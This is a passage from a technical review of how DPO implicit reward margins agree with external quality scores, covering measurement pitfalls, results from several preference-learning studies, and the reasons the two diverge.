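| Variant | Reward accuracy | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally represented | 80.0% | 0.366 | 0.245 |
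| Strong preferences over-represented | 71.1% | 0.369 | 0.364 |

The first variant has much higher accuracy, the two have equal rho, and the second has higher r. Chittepu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the size of the score gap, and the plot partly explains the difference. The first variant gets more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. Overall accuracy counts errors on weak and strong preferences equally, so reporting accuracy for several ranges of the external margin is more informative.

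### The orientation of a pair

Entering every pair a second time in reverse, with both margins negated, adds no information but raises rho for the five pairs from 0.30 to 0.65.

| Statistic | Each pair once | Each pair in both orders | Absolute margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 80% | 80% | Not applicable |
| Spearman's rho | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
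| Pearson's r | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Mean gap after rescaling | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The increase comes from agreement in sign. Half of the external margins in the doubled data are negative and half are positive, so an implicit margin with the correct sign usually falls in the correct half of the ranking, whatever its size. If a share $p$ of the pairs agree in sign and the sizes of the margins are otherwise unrelated, rho in a large doubled dataset is about $0.75(2p-1)$. Sign agreement of 70% therefore gives a rho of about 0.30, even if larger score gaps don't tend to go with larger implicit margins.

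Random orientation has the same effect. If a file lists the two responses in arbitrary order and the analyst subtracts the second value from the first, about half of the margins change sign, and in a large dataset the expected rho is the same as for the doubled dataset. Both versions measure a mixture of direction and size. To test only whether the orderings agree, the analyst has to enter each pair once, with the chosen response first, and report sign agreement separately.

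Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a different procedure in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They show each pair to a judge model in both orders and average the two results, because judges can favour a response for its position. This still gives one judgement per pair.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of a margin. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), which concerns image generators, defines the external margin as the absolute difference between two reward scores. This loses no information, because the same reward also determines which image is preferred. Taking absolute values of the implicit margins, however, hides whether the policy prefers the right response. In the five pairs, it raises rho to 0.60, because pair 4's preference for the wrong response now counts as a weak preference for the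 right one. The statistic then tests whether the policy separates responses most widely where the scorer does, regardless of which response the policy prefers.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

An analyst can pool margins from different prompts, but not individual rewards. Suppose the responses to one prompt have scores of 2 and 3 and implicit rewards of 5 and 6, while those to another have scores of 8 and 9 and implicit rewards of 1 and 2. Scores and rewards agree perfectly within each prompt, and all the margins equal 1. Yet Spearman's rho between scores and rewards across all four responses is −0.6.

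The part of a reward model's score that depends only on the prompt can carry information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which cannot change any ranking within a prompt. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from the whole dataset. For all six main reward models, the subtraction lowered the average human rating of the selected responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a separate experiment, the model that ranked responses within prompts most accurately (76.1% of pairs, against 75.3% for another model) selected responses rated 0.118 points lower than the other model's. Agreement between margins therefore does not guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts.

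When a dataset has several responses per prompt, the analyst can rank them by quality score and by implicit reward, compute rho or tau for each prompt, and average over prompts. This within-prompt correlation measures whether the policy orders responses to the same prompt correctly. The across-prompt correlation of margins measures whether gap sizes are comparable between prompts, and it can be low even when the within-prompt correlation is high. For example, if a score gap of 1 goes with an implicit margin of 10 on one prompt, and a score gap of 3 goes with a margin of 2 on another, the policy ranks the responses correctly on both prompts but gives the larger margin to the smaller score gap.

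An average over prompts can hide wide variation. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) therefore compares a large judge model's scores with a small one's using the mean correlation, the median and the share of questions with a positive correlation. On an arithmetic task, the mean rho is 0.15, the median is 0.19 and rho is positive for 62.0% of questions, so the two judges' scores are uncorrelated or negatively correlated on more than a third of them.

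Pooling can also mislead when each data point is a whole model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares reward accuracy with the quality of the text that models generate. For IPO, a relative of DPO, the two have a weak positive correlation across all models because larger models are better at both, but the correlation disappears among models of the same size.

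### Ranking five responses

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) use the within-prompt approach in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They took 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and collected five responses to each from four instruction-tuned models, one of which they sampled at two settings. They scored the responses with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They kept a prompt only if every two adjacent responses in the ranking differed by at least 0.5 points, which left 2,279 prompts, 369 of them for testing.

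This protocol scores each response by its length-normalised log-probability under the policy, so it tests a SimPO-style reward, not DPO's implicit reward. Before preference training, the correlation would be undefined for DPO's implicit reward, but length-normalised log-probability already gives the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model a mean rho of 0.439. A low correlation under this protocol would not show that the implicit reward ranks responses incorrectly, because implicit rewards can follow the correct ranking even when the policy's probabilities do not.

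The paper reports several statistics for each model. The table compares the base model and one version of the paper's method with a hypothetical policy that always puts the worst response last and orders the other four at random.

| Average over prompts | Base model | After training | Worst response last, others at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.439 | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.359 | 0.399 | 0.400 |
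| Pairs in the right order | 67.9% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Best response ranked first | 29.3% | 28.4% | 25.0% |
| Whole ranking correct | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The second and third rows contain the same information, since without ties the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. Training improved the overall ranking but made the model slightly less likely to put the best response first (fourth row), which is what matters to someone who wants to pick a single answer.

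The imaginary policy, which recognises only the worst response, comes very close to the trained model. The averages therefore can't rule out that the trained model also recognises only the worst response, though they don't prove it. The data make this plausible because one of the five responses came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Before filtering, that response was the worst of the five on 80% of prompts, with an average reward of 4.0 against 16.7 to 18.7 for the others. Accuracy for each pair of ranks, such as first against second, would show whether the trained model can also rank the better responses. The filter also makes the task easier than ranking ordinary responses, so these correlations are not comparable with those from unfiltered data.

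### Ties in the scores

Judge models often grade in whole numbers, so many responses get the same score and many pairs have the same margin. Implicit margins almost never tie because they are sums of many decimals. If the judge in the five-pair example had rounded pair 1's margin up from 0.5 to 1, it would have tied with pair 2's. Rho, calculated as Pearson's r on averaged ranks, would fall from 0.30 to 0.21, and tau-b would fall from 0.20 to 0.11, even though the policy had not changed.

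The correction in tau-b doesn't solve this problem. If half of all comparisons are tied in the scores and none in the implicit margins, tau-b cannot exceed 0.71 even when the policy orders every untied comparison correctly. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar imbalance in English-German translation data, where human experts' scores tied in 53% of comparisons, but scores from two leading metrics that output decimals tied in only about 1%.

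Deutsch and colleagues give an example of six translations that experts score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which misjudges one of the 15 comparisons. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six ties. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer the share of comparisons that a metric gets right, including correctly predicted ties, which is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. They also add a calibration step that introduces ties, so that metrics with decimal outputs can predict them too. For implicit margins, this could mean treating any value below a chosen threshold as zero.

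Within a prompt, rho, tau-b and Pearson's r are all undefined if every response has the same score. Software usually drops such prompts from the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that dropping them can give a worse metric a higher average. When they rounded one metric's outputs to a few whole numbers, its average tau-b rose sharply, because the responses to many difficult prompts became tied and those prompts were dropped.

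Sign agreement depends on how the analyst treats pairs with an external margin of exactly zero. Suppose these ties make up 20% of a dataset and the policy agrees with the scorer on 80% of the other pairs. Sign agreement is 80% if the analyst leaves the ties out, 74% if each counts as half right, and 64% if each counts as wrong. Leaving them out also hides how the policy treats them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested DPO models on held-out pairs of equally good translations and found that most of the implied preference probabilities were close to 0 or 1, when they should have been near 0.5. The average absolute implicit margin on tied pairs would reveal this, but a signed average could be close to zero because large positive and negative margins cancel.

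### Training pairs and response length

DPO increases the implicit margin on the pairs it trains on, so sign agreement on those pairs partly measures how well the model has fitted its labels. Only held-out pairs show whether the reward generalises, and longer training can affect agreement on training and held-out pairs differently. When Chittepu and colleagues trained ordinary DPO for a second pass over the same data, its accuracy on test pairs fell from 71.2% to 68.4%. No prompt should appear in both sets, because training on one pair of answers to a prompt may make another pair easier to rank. Haldar and colleagues divided their prompts before generating any responses.

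*RMGAP* (2026), a test set for reward models, follows the usual practice and scores DPO models by the sum of the token-level log-ratios, without dividing by length. Dividing can reverse the sign of the margin. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token response by 10 and that of a 60-token response by 6. The sum favours the shorter response, but the average favours the longer one, which lost 0.05 per token against 0.10. Both calculations are valid, but only the sum is the reward in the derivation of DPO. Since the sum has more room to vary in long responses, it also helps to check whether the correlation persists among pairs of similar length.

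### Sampling error

Five pairs are too few to support any conclusion. The standard 95% interval for their Pearson correlation runs from −0.58 to 0.97, and the exact interval for their sign agreement runs from 28% to 99%. With 2,000 pairs, the size of the binarised UltraFeedback test set, a correlation near 0.3 still has an interval of about ±0.04.

Published intervals often cover the variation from retraining the model and testing it on the same pairs, rather than the variation from the choice of pairs. Chittepu and colleagues trained with six random seeds and give an interval of ±0.004 for ordinary DPO's correlation with the scores, which is ten times narrower than the error from the choice of pairs. Haldar and colleagues also base their standard errors on seeds. With their 369 prompts of five responses each, a policy that ranked at random would have an average rho within about ±0.05 of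 zero, so their reported −0.043 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model is compatible with no relationship.

A bootstrap can account for variation from both the sample of prompts and the training seed. The analyst resamples the prompts with replacement, recomputes the statistic and repeats this many times. Whole prompts have to be resampled, rather than individual pairs, because pairs that share a prompt are related. Five responses to a prompt, for example, make ten pairs but only four independent differences. Entering each pair in both orders also doubles the rows without adding evidence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample prompts and training seeds together in their main experiment. They also evaluate rival models on the same resampled prompts, so that variation common to both models cancels out when they take the difference.

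### What a report of agreement must state

Measured agreement can depend on small choices that papers rarely mention in the main text. The annual shared task on translation metrics that Deutsch and colleagues study used four versions of Kendall's tau between 2010 and 2022, so values from different years may not be comparable. One of the reward models in *Poolwise* has both a helpfulness output and a combined output, and either could serve as the score. Haldar and colleagues found exact ties on 11.5% of their complete prompts, which they attribute to running a reward model in a 16-bit number format.

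| Part of the measurement | What to state |
|---|---|
| Quality score | Scorer and version, rubric or prompt, which output or average, number format |
| Implicit margin | Policy checkpoint, reference policy, $\beta$, sum or average over tokens, handling of truncated responses |
| Data | Dataset and split, source of the labels, responses per prompt, filters and how many pairs they removed |
| Orientation | Chosen response first, random order or both orders; signed or absolute margins |
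| Statistic | Exact formula, treatment of ties, pooled or averaged over prompts, number of prompts with undefined values |
| Interval | Whether it covers the choice of prompts, the training seed or both |

If a paper published both margins for every pair, along with the prompt's identifier and the two response lengths, readers could recompute most of these statistics and draw the scatter plot.

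## How closely the two agree in trained models

Few studies compare external score gaps with implicit reward margins pair by pair, and those that do use policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the most detailed study, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.3 after ordinary DPO and 0.39 after the best of the alternative training methods tested.

### Scatter plots from a lightly trained policy

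*Less is More* plots external against implicit margins for the pairs in UltraFeedback. The external margins come from Skywork-Reward, which was then the leading reward model of its size on the RewardBench leaderboard. The implicit margins come from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 policy trained on 2,000 random pairs. The dataset has 61,135 pairs, so the policy never trained on about 97% of them.

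The correlation between external and implicit margins is weak. Pairs with a large positive implicit margin have external margins that range from strongly positive to strongly negative, and vice versa. The correlation is minimal on all four additional datasets plotted in an appendix, which cover summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and two versions of UltraFeedback with responses from Llama and Mistral models. The study gives no correlation coefficients, so readers can't tell exactly how weak these correlations are.

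Implicit margins from different models agree much more closely with each other than with the reward model. Those of the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 correlate strongly with those of the 3-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback and on two other datasets. The weak correlation with the reward model therefore can't be explained by the implicit margins being mostly random error from a short training run, because two models would not share that error. However, the models belong to one family, learn from the same kind of labels and score the same texts, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias, for example toward long responses, as easily as a sound judgement of quality.

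A third plot compares two reward models. A language model generated several responses to each prompt, and the pair with the largest score gap under the first reward model was selected. The second reward model, which performs about as well on RewardBench, gave similar scores to both responses in many of these pairs. This is partly a selection effect, because the largest of several gaps tends to be one that the first model overestimated. Still, external margins from two good reward models can differ considerably, and a policy's implicit margins could not match both.

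### Learning which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues tried to bring the implicit margin closer to the strength of a preference without using numerical ratings in training. Ratings are hard to calibrate, since two annotators who agree on which response is better may still give different scores. Their alternative is to compare two preferences. If A beats B and C beats D, the annotator decides which win is clearer. A label in favour of the first means that

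$$r(A)-r(B)>r(C)-r(D)$$

The two preferences can belong to different prompts.

In the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues derived these judgements from scores, without annotators. They computed the score gap of each pair in the binarised UltraFeedback, compared the gaps of two pairs at a time, and discarded the scores. They made 120,000 comparisons, twice the number of pairs, in two ways. Iterative sampling matches each pair in turn with two weaker ones. Random sampling draws two pairs and labels the one with the larger gap as stronger.

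For a stronger preference $s$ and a weaker one $w$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m_\theta(s)-\operatorname{clip}_{[0,10]}\big(m_{\bar\theta}(w)\big)\Big)$$

where $m$ is the implicit margin. The weaker pair's margin serves as the target margin for the stronger pair. No gradient flows through it, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues limit the target to between 0 and 10 and compute it with $\bar\theta$, a slowly moving average of the policy's parameters. If this averaged policy has the weaker preference backwards, the target is 0 and the loss becomes ordinary DPO on the stronger pair.

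Only the stronger pair in each comparison receives a gradient, so the sampling method determines which pairs the policy learns from. Iterative sampling trains the policy on every pair twice. Random sampling trains it an average of 3.6 times on a pair whose gap is at the 90th percentile, and 0.4 times on a pair at the 10th.

### Correlations with the score gaps

The study compares these two methods with four others. One is ordinary DPO, and another adds a fixed target margin of 1 to every pair. The other two use the UltraFeedback scores directly. One sets each pair's target margin to its score gap, and the other multiplies each pair's loss by the gap. All policies start from a model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's example answers and train for one pass over their training set with $\beta=0.1$. The table compares implicit margins with score gaps on test pairs. The Llama-3.2-3B results are averages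 over six training seeds, and the Llama-3.1-8B results have no intervals.

| Variant | Rho, 3B | Pearson's r, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Rho, 8B | Pearson's r, 8B | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.300 | 0.294 | 71.2% | 0.324 | 0.315 | 69% |
| Fixed target margin of 1 | 0.298 | 0.293 | 71.2% | 0.324 | 0.316 | 69% |
| Score gap as target margin | 0.345 | 0.343 | 71.9% | 0.372 | 0.379 | 70% |
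| Score gap as weight | 0.345 | 0.338 | 72.1% | 0.367 | 0.363 | 71% |
| Strength comparisons, iterative | 0.366 | 0.245 | 80.0% | 0.387 | 0.218 | 82% |
| Strength comparisons, random | 0.369 | 0.364 | 71.1% | 0.387 | 0.396 | 71% |

A rho of 0.30 is low. If the two margins were normally distributed, the policy would correctly identify the stronger of two preferences about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training specifically on this comparison raises the figure to about 63%.

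The fixed target margin doesn't change the correlation, as expected, because it is the same for every pair. Using the score gap as the target margin raises the correlation on new pairs only from 0.30 to 0.35, even though the loss then includes the size of every training pair's gap. The low correlation is therefore at most partly due to binary labels not recording the size of a preference.

The amount of training data has a larger effect. Chittepu and colleagues also used ordinary DPO to train the same 3-billion-parameter model on two smaller samples of UltraFeedback.

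| Training pairs | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.144 | 0.117 | 62.8% |
| 7,500 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 64.0% |
| About 60,000 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 71.2% |

The scatter plots in *Less is More* come from a policy trained on 2,000 pairs. Based on this trend, that policy's implicit reward margins would correlate weakly with any scorer, so the plots probably understate the agreement that full training would produce. The comparison is rough because one study measures agreement with a reward model and the other with GPT-4's scores.

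### Why the most accurate variant does not correlate best

Iterative sampling gives the highest accuracy, by eight percentage points, but the lowest Pearson correlation. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a policy can score well while getting the sizes wrong.

Chittepu and colleagues found that iterative sampling gets more weak preferences right than random sampling does, but fewer strong ones. This is probably because it trains on weak preferences as often as strong ones. Spearman's rho was about the same for both methods, but Pearson's r was lower for iterative sampling. The researchers infer that its margins rank preferences about as well but have a curved relationship with the score gaps. A few very large implicit margins would also lower r without lowering rho, and breaking accuracy down by preference strength can't distinguish between these explanations.

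The gain in accuracy does not seem to come from the strength labels. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of up to 0.5, at which point the labels contain no information about which preference is stronger. The correlations fell as the noise increased, but the accuracy of the iterative variant rose slightly. In another experiment, they flipped labels more often when the two score gaps were similar. At the highest noise setting, a comparison between gaps that differ by 2 points kept its correct label with probability 0.53. Accuracy at that setting was 84.3%, compared with 80.6% at the lowest noise setting.

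Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the noise stops the policy from overfitting to weak preferences. They may be right, but if almost random strength labels give the best accuracy, some other part of the method must produce the improvement over ordinary DPO. One candidate is the target margins, which change as the policy learns. The strength labels do affect the correlations, as one would expect if they teach order rather than direction.

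The high accuracy also does not carry over to some other kinds of pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward ranks a known better response first, the iterative variant scored higher than ordinary DPO on chat (87.7% versus 75.7%) but lower on reasoning (69.8% versus 75.9%). Random sampling had the best overall score, at 78.9%. Implicit rewards can also score well below dedicated reward models. On *RMGAP*, which tests whether rewards generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, averaged 55.4%, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0%.

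### Margins on tied pairs

When two responses have equal scores, the implicit margin should be close to zero, whatever the units of the score. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tests this on Chinese-English translation. BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model, produced 32 translations of each sentence. BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human translation, scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

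The study trained one policy with DPO on clear pairs only and another on both clear and tied pairs, treating the slightly better translation in each tied pair as the chosen one. It also tested two variants of DPO, named after the Rao-Kupper and Davidson preference models, which assign a probability to ties and so push the margins of tied pairs toward zero. The table gives implicit margins on held-out sentences for $\beta=0.1$. The typical size is the root mean square of the margins, which ignores their sign and is calculated from the reported mean and standard deviation.

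| Training | Clear pairs, mean ± SD | Tied pairs, mean ± SD | Typical size, clear | Typical size, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper variant, both kinds | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Davidson variant, both kinds | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

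After DPO on clear pairs only, the typical size of the margin on a tied pair is 13.2, nearly as large as on a clear pair, even though margins on tied pairs average close to zero. Including tied pairs in ordinary DPO shrinks the margins on both kinds, but it shrinks those on tied pairs less, leaving them slightly larger than those on clear pairs. A higher $\beta$ separates the two kinds somewhat better. With $\beta=1$ and clear pairs only, the typical size is 7.9 on tied pairs and 14.9 on clear ones.

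The study also used the margins to classify pairs. Under its Rao-Kupper rule, a pair counts as a tie when the implied preference probability is between 30% and 70%, or equivalently when the margin is within 0.85 of zero. For the policy trained on clear pairs, this rule recognised 33% of tied pairs and 87% of clear ones. The policy therefore usually favours the better translation when the scores are far apart, but its margins also fall outside the tie range for two thirds of the pairs whose scores are almost equal. Some of those preferences may be justified, since BLEURT can give the same score to translations that a reader would judge to be of different quality.

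### Whether closer agreement goes with better output

Most developers care about a policy's implicit margins only if the margins are informative about the text it produces. Chittepu and colleagues therefore had each policy answer test prompts and compared its answers with those of ordinary DPO. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, judged the answers. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. In a second experiment, they used 5,000 preferences and asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two preferences was stronger. This is closer to how a developer would collect such labels.

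| Variant (Llama-3.2-3B) | Rho, about 60,000 pairs | Win rate | Rho, 5,000 pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (the opponent) | 0.300 | 50% by definition | 0.144 | 50% by definition |
| Fixed target margin of 1 | 0.298 | 54.9% | 0.128 | 53.1% |
| Score gap as target margin | 0.345 | 61.3% | 0.124 | 56.9% |
| Score gap as weight | 0.345 | 53.7% | 0.173 | 50.7% |
| Strength comparisons, iterative | 0.366 | 57.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
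| Strength comparisons, random | 0.369 | 62.4% | 0.165 | 62.2% |

Random sampling has the best win rate in both experiments. It also leads on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2% in the larger experiment, compared with 12.4% for the next-best method. The iterative variant comes third with UltraRM, despite its 80% accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discriminative and generative performance, in which learning weak and possibly mistaken preferences makes the policy learn strong ones less well.

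The evidence is mixed on whether policies with a higher correlation (rho) also have a higher win rate. Across the six policies in the larger experiment, rho and win rate have a rank correlation of about 0.6. Across the five in the smaller experiment, it is −0.2, mainly because using the score gap as a target margin gives a low rho but a high win rate, while using it as a weight gives a high rho but a low win rate. With so few policies, neither rank correlation is distinguishable from zero.

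Another experiment varies the number of strength comparisons while keeping the same 7,500 preferences. These are the results for random sampling.

| Comparisons per preference | Spearman's rho | Accuracy | Win rate over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.264 | 66% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.256 | 66% | 77% |
| 8 | 0.245 | 65% | 77% |
| 16 | 0.235 | 66% | 72% |

As the number of comparisons per preference rises from one to four, the win rate increases by 20 points while rho falls slightly. The policy with four comparisons trains on four times as many examples as the ordinary DPO policy it competes with, so the win rate partly reflects longer training. Correlation and output also need not be closely linked. Doubling every implicit margin leaves rho, Pearson's r and accuracy unchanged, but it moves the policy further from the reference, which can change its answers completely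 and so affect the win rate.

Chittepu and colleagues checked whether extra training explains their results on the full dataset by giving the older methods a second pass. Accuracy fell for all of them. The win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1% with the score gap as the target margin, but rose from 53.7% to 59.5% with the score gap as a weight. None matched the 62.4% that random sampling reached after one pass. The strength labels may explain only part of that 62.4%, because random sampling still won 59% of the time with the almost random labels of the noise experiment.

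Their theoretical explanation for the trade-off is a bound on the error of a linear reward trained with target margins $m_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{\hat L}{\log 2}+2\Lambda R\,\sqrt{\frac{h}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average training loss over $n$ pairs, $h$ is the average of $1/m_i^2$, $\Lambda$ limits the size of the reward's weights, and $R$ limits the size of the differences between responses. Small target margins increase the second term. One pair with a margin of 0.1 contributes as much to $h$ as 100 pairs with a margin of 1. Iterative sampling includes more weak preferences, so its bound is looser. This argument is incomplete because larger target margins also raise $\hat L$. The theorem also covers only test pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, while Chittepu and colleagues use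 it to explain results on different data. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, the iterative variant was more accurate.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It measures the DPO loss on labelled response pairs from AlpacaEval 2 at successive points in supervised fine-tuning, and finds that a lower loss goes with better results on the same benchmark. A low loss means that the implicit reward agrees with the labels, so closer agreement and better output occur together here. However, both could simply improve as training proceeds, and the pairs come from the same source as the final test.

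In an earlier experiment, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which kind of agreement with human preferences makes a reward model useful for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with 16,038 human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The researchers used each of nine reward models to choose between responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a copy of that model with DPO on each set of choices, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena.

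LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* found that a reward model's accuracy on human judgements was the best predictor of how well people liked the resulting policy. The correlation reached 0.80 when the calculation emphasised the reward model's weakest categories of prompt. Spearman and Kendall correlations were almost useless as predictors. The 0.80 figure is the highest from several ways of combining the categories, and with only nine reward models, its 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.96.

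Frick and colleagues computed their rank correlations on whole models, so their results do not show that rank correlations are a poor measure of agreement in general. They compared each reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the ranking from people's votes. On hard prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picked the human favourite in only 56.6% of pairs of answers but ranked the 20 models with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Each language model appears in about 500 of those pairs, so the errors average out in the ranking, but not in DPO, which learns from single pairs. The policy trained with this reward model scored 1173 on Chatbot Arena, slightly below the 1178 of the model it started from. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a Spearman correlation of only 0.76 but an accuracy of 62.1%, and its policy scored 1204.

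The experiment therefore supports measuring agreement on individual pairs. None of its metrics tests whether the order of score gaps across pairs matters, and it evaluates external scorers rather than implicit margins. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) extends this work to individual users' preferences. It reports that its accuracy scores predict the quality of the resulting output better than other benchmarks' scores do, both when a reward model picks the best of several responses and when it guides reinforcement learning.

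## Why the policy's margin departs from the score

A rank correlation of about 0.3 leaves most of the variation in implicit margins unexplained. Errors in the scores account for some of it, but the margins would differ even from a perfect judge's scores, because practical training rarely meets the conditions for exact agreement. Besides quality, a margin can depend on the reference policy, the amount of training, the responses' length and exact wording, and features that happened to accompany the chosen responses in the training data. Some of these factors reverse a margin's sign, while others mainly change the order or size of margins, so each needs its own test.

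### The reference policy's order

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most preference-trained models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The paper used it to test the conventional view that preference training makes chosen responses more likely than rejected ones.

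Yang and colleagues' condition implies that even an optimal policy can leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, so Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal policy's accuracy from the share of raters who prefer each response. If 73.1% prefer the chosen response and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy makes it more likely than the rejected one unless its log-probability started more than 10 units lower. The table compares four models with this ideal on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. Because the ideal depends on $\beta$, the table gives its median over a range of $\beta$ values.

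| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, per-token average | Ideal, per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfalls range from 19 to 59 percentage points. To see how they arise, Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order.

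The DPO loss permits this. Let $c$ be the log-probability lead that the reference gives the rejected response. The chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one only when the implicit margin exceeds $\beta c$, or equivalently when the pair's loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The last column of the next table shows how much weight the pair still has in the gradient at that point. All values are for $\beta=0.1$.

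| Reference's lead for the rejected response | Implicit margin needed | Loss at that margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Leads of 50 are not unusual, given the spread that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The implicit reward may still order the responses correctly when the policy does not. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a lead of 50 and training brings the implicit margin to 2. The implied preference for the chosen response is then 88%, but the rejected response is still about ten trillion times as likely as the chosen one. The pair is therefore correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues make this distinction but prefer ranking accuracy, for the same reason that Meng and colleagues dropped the reference.

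Later work sometimes conflates the two. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding as a failure to correct rankings that the implicit reward model had wrong before training, although DPO's implicit margins all start at zero, so there is no initial ranking to correct. The method multiplies each pair's loss by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the implied probability of the chosen response, so pairs with large negative margins count for less than in DPO. With $\gamma=0.05$, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 to 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Emphasising the misranked pairs instead gave worse results than DPO. This suggests that pairs the policy keeps misranking are poor training material, perhaps because some have mistaken labels, but it isn't evidence that the reference model is responsible.

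If the reference model ranks two responses wrongly, this should not in principle affect the sign, order or size of DPO's implicit margins, because DPO subtracts the reference's log-probabilities. At the start of training, every pair has the same gradient weight of 0.5, whichever response the reference makes more likely. The reference can still affect the margins in one indirect way. No probability can exceed 1, so a response's implicit reward cannot exceed $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If the reference already gives a short answer a probability of 0.9, its implicit reward can rise by only 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$, and a larger margin has to come from making the rejected response less likely. This can change the size of margins and therefore their order. SimPO does not subtract the reference's log-probabilities, so its margins start with any sign errors in the model's initial probabilities.

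A simple check is to split held-out pairs by whether the reference model ranks them correctly and compute sign agreement for each group. If the implicit margin agrees with the scores equally often in both groups, the reference model's ranking does not cause the disagreement. Ranking accuracy will normally differ greatly between the groups.

### How long training lasts

As a pair's implicit margin $m$ grows, its gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks but never reaches zero, which is why a single fixed label sets no stopping point. For a single pair whose margin responds to the gradient at a constant rate $k$, the margin after training time $t$ satisfies

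$$\frac{dm}{dt}=k\,\sigma(-m)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m+e^{m}=1+kt$$

Once the margin is large, it grows with the logarithm of training time. A pair with a margin of 5 needs about ten times as much total training to reach 7.3. The equation does not include the score gap, so the margin depends on how easily the policy can fit the pair and when the developer stops training.

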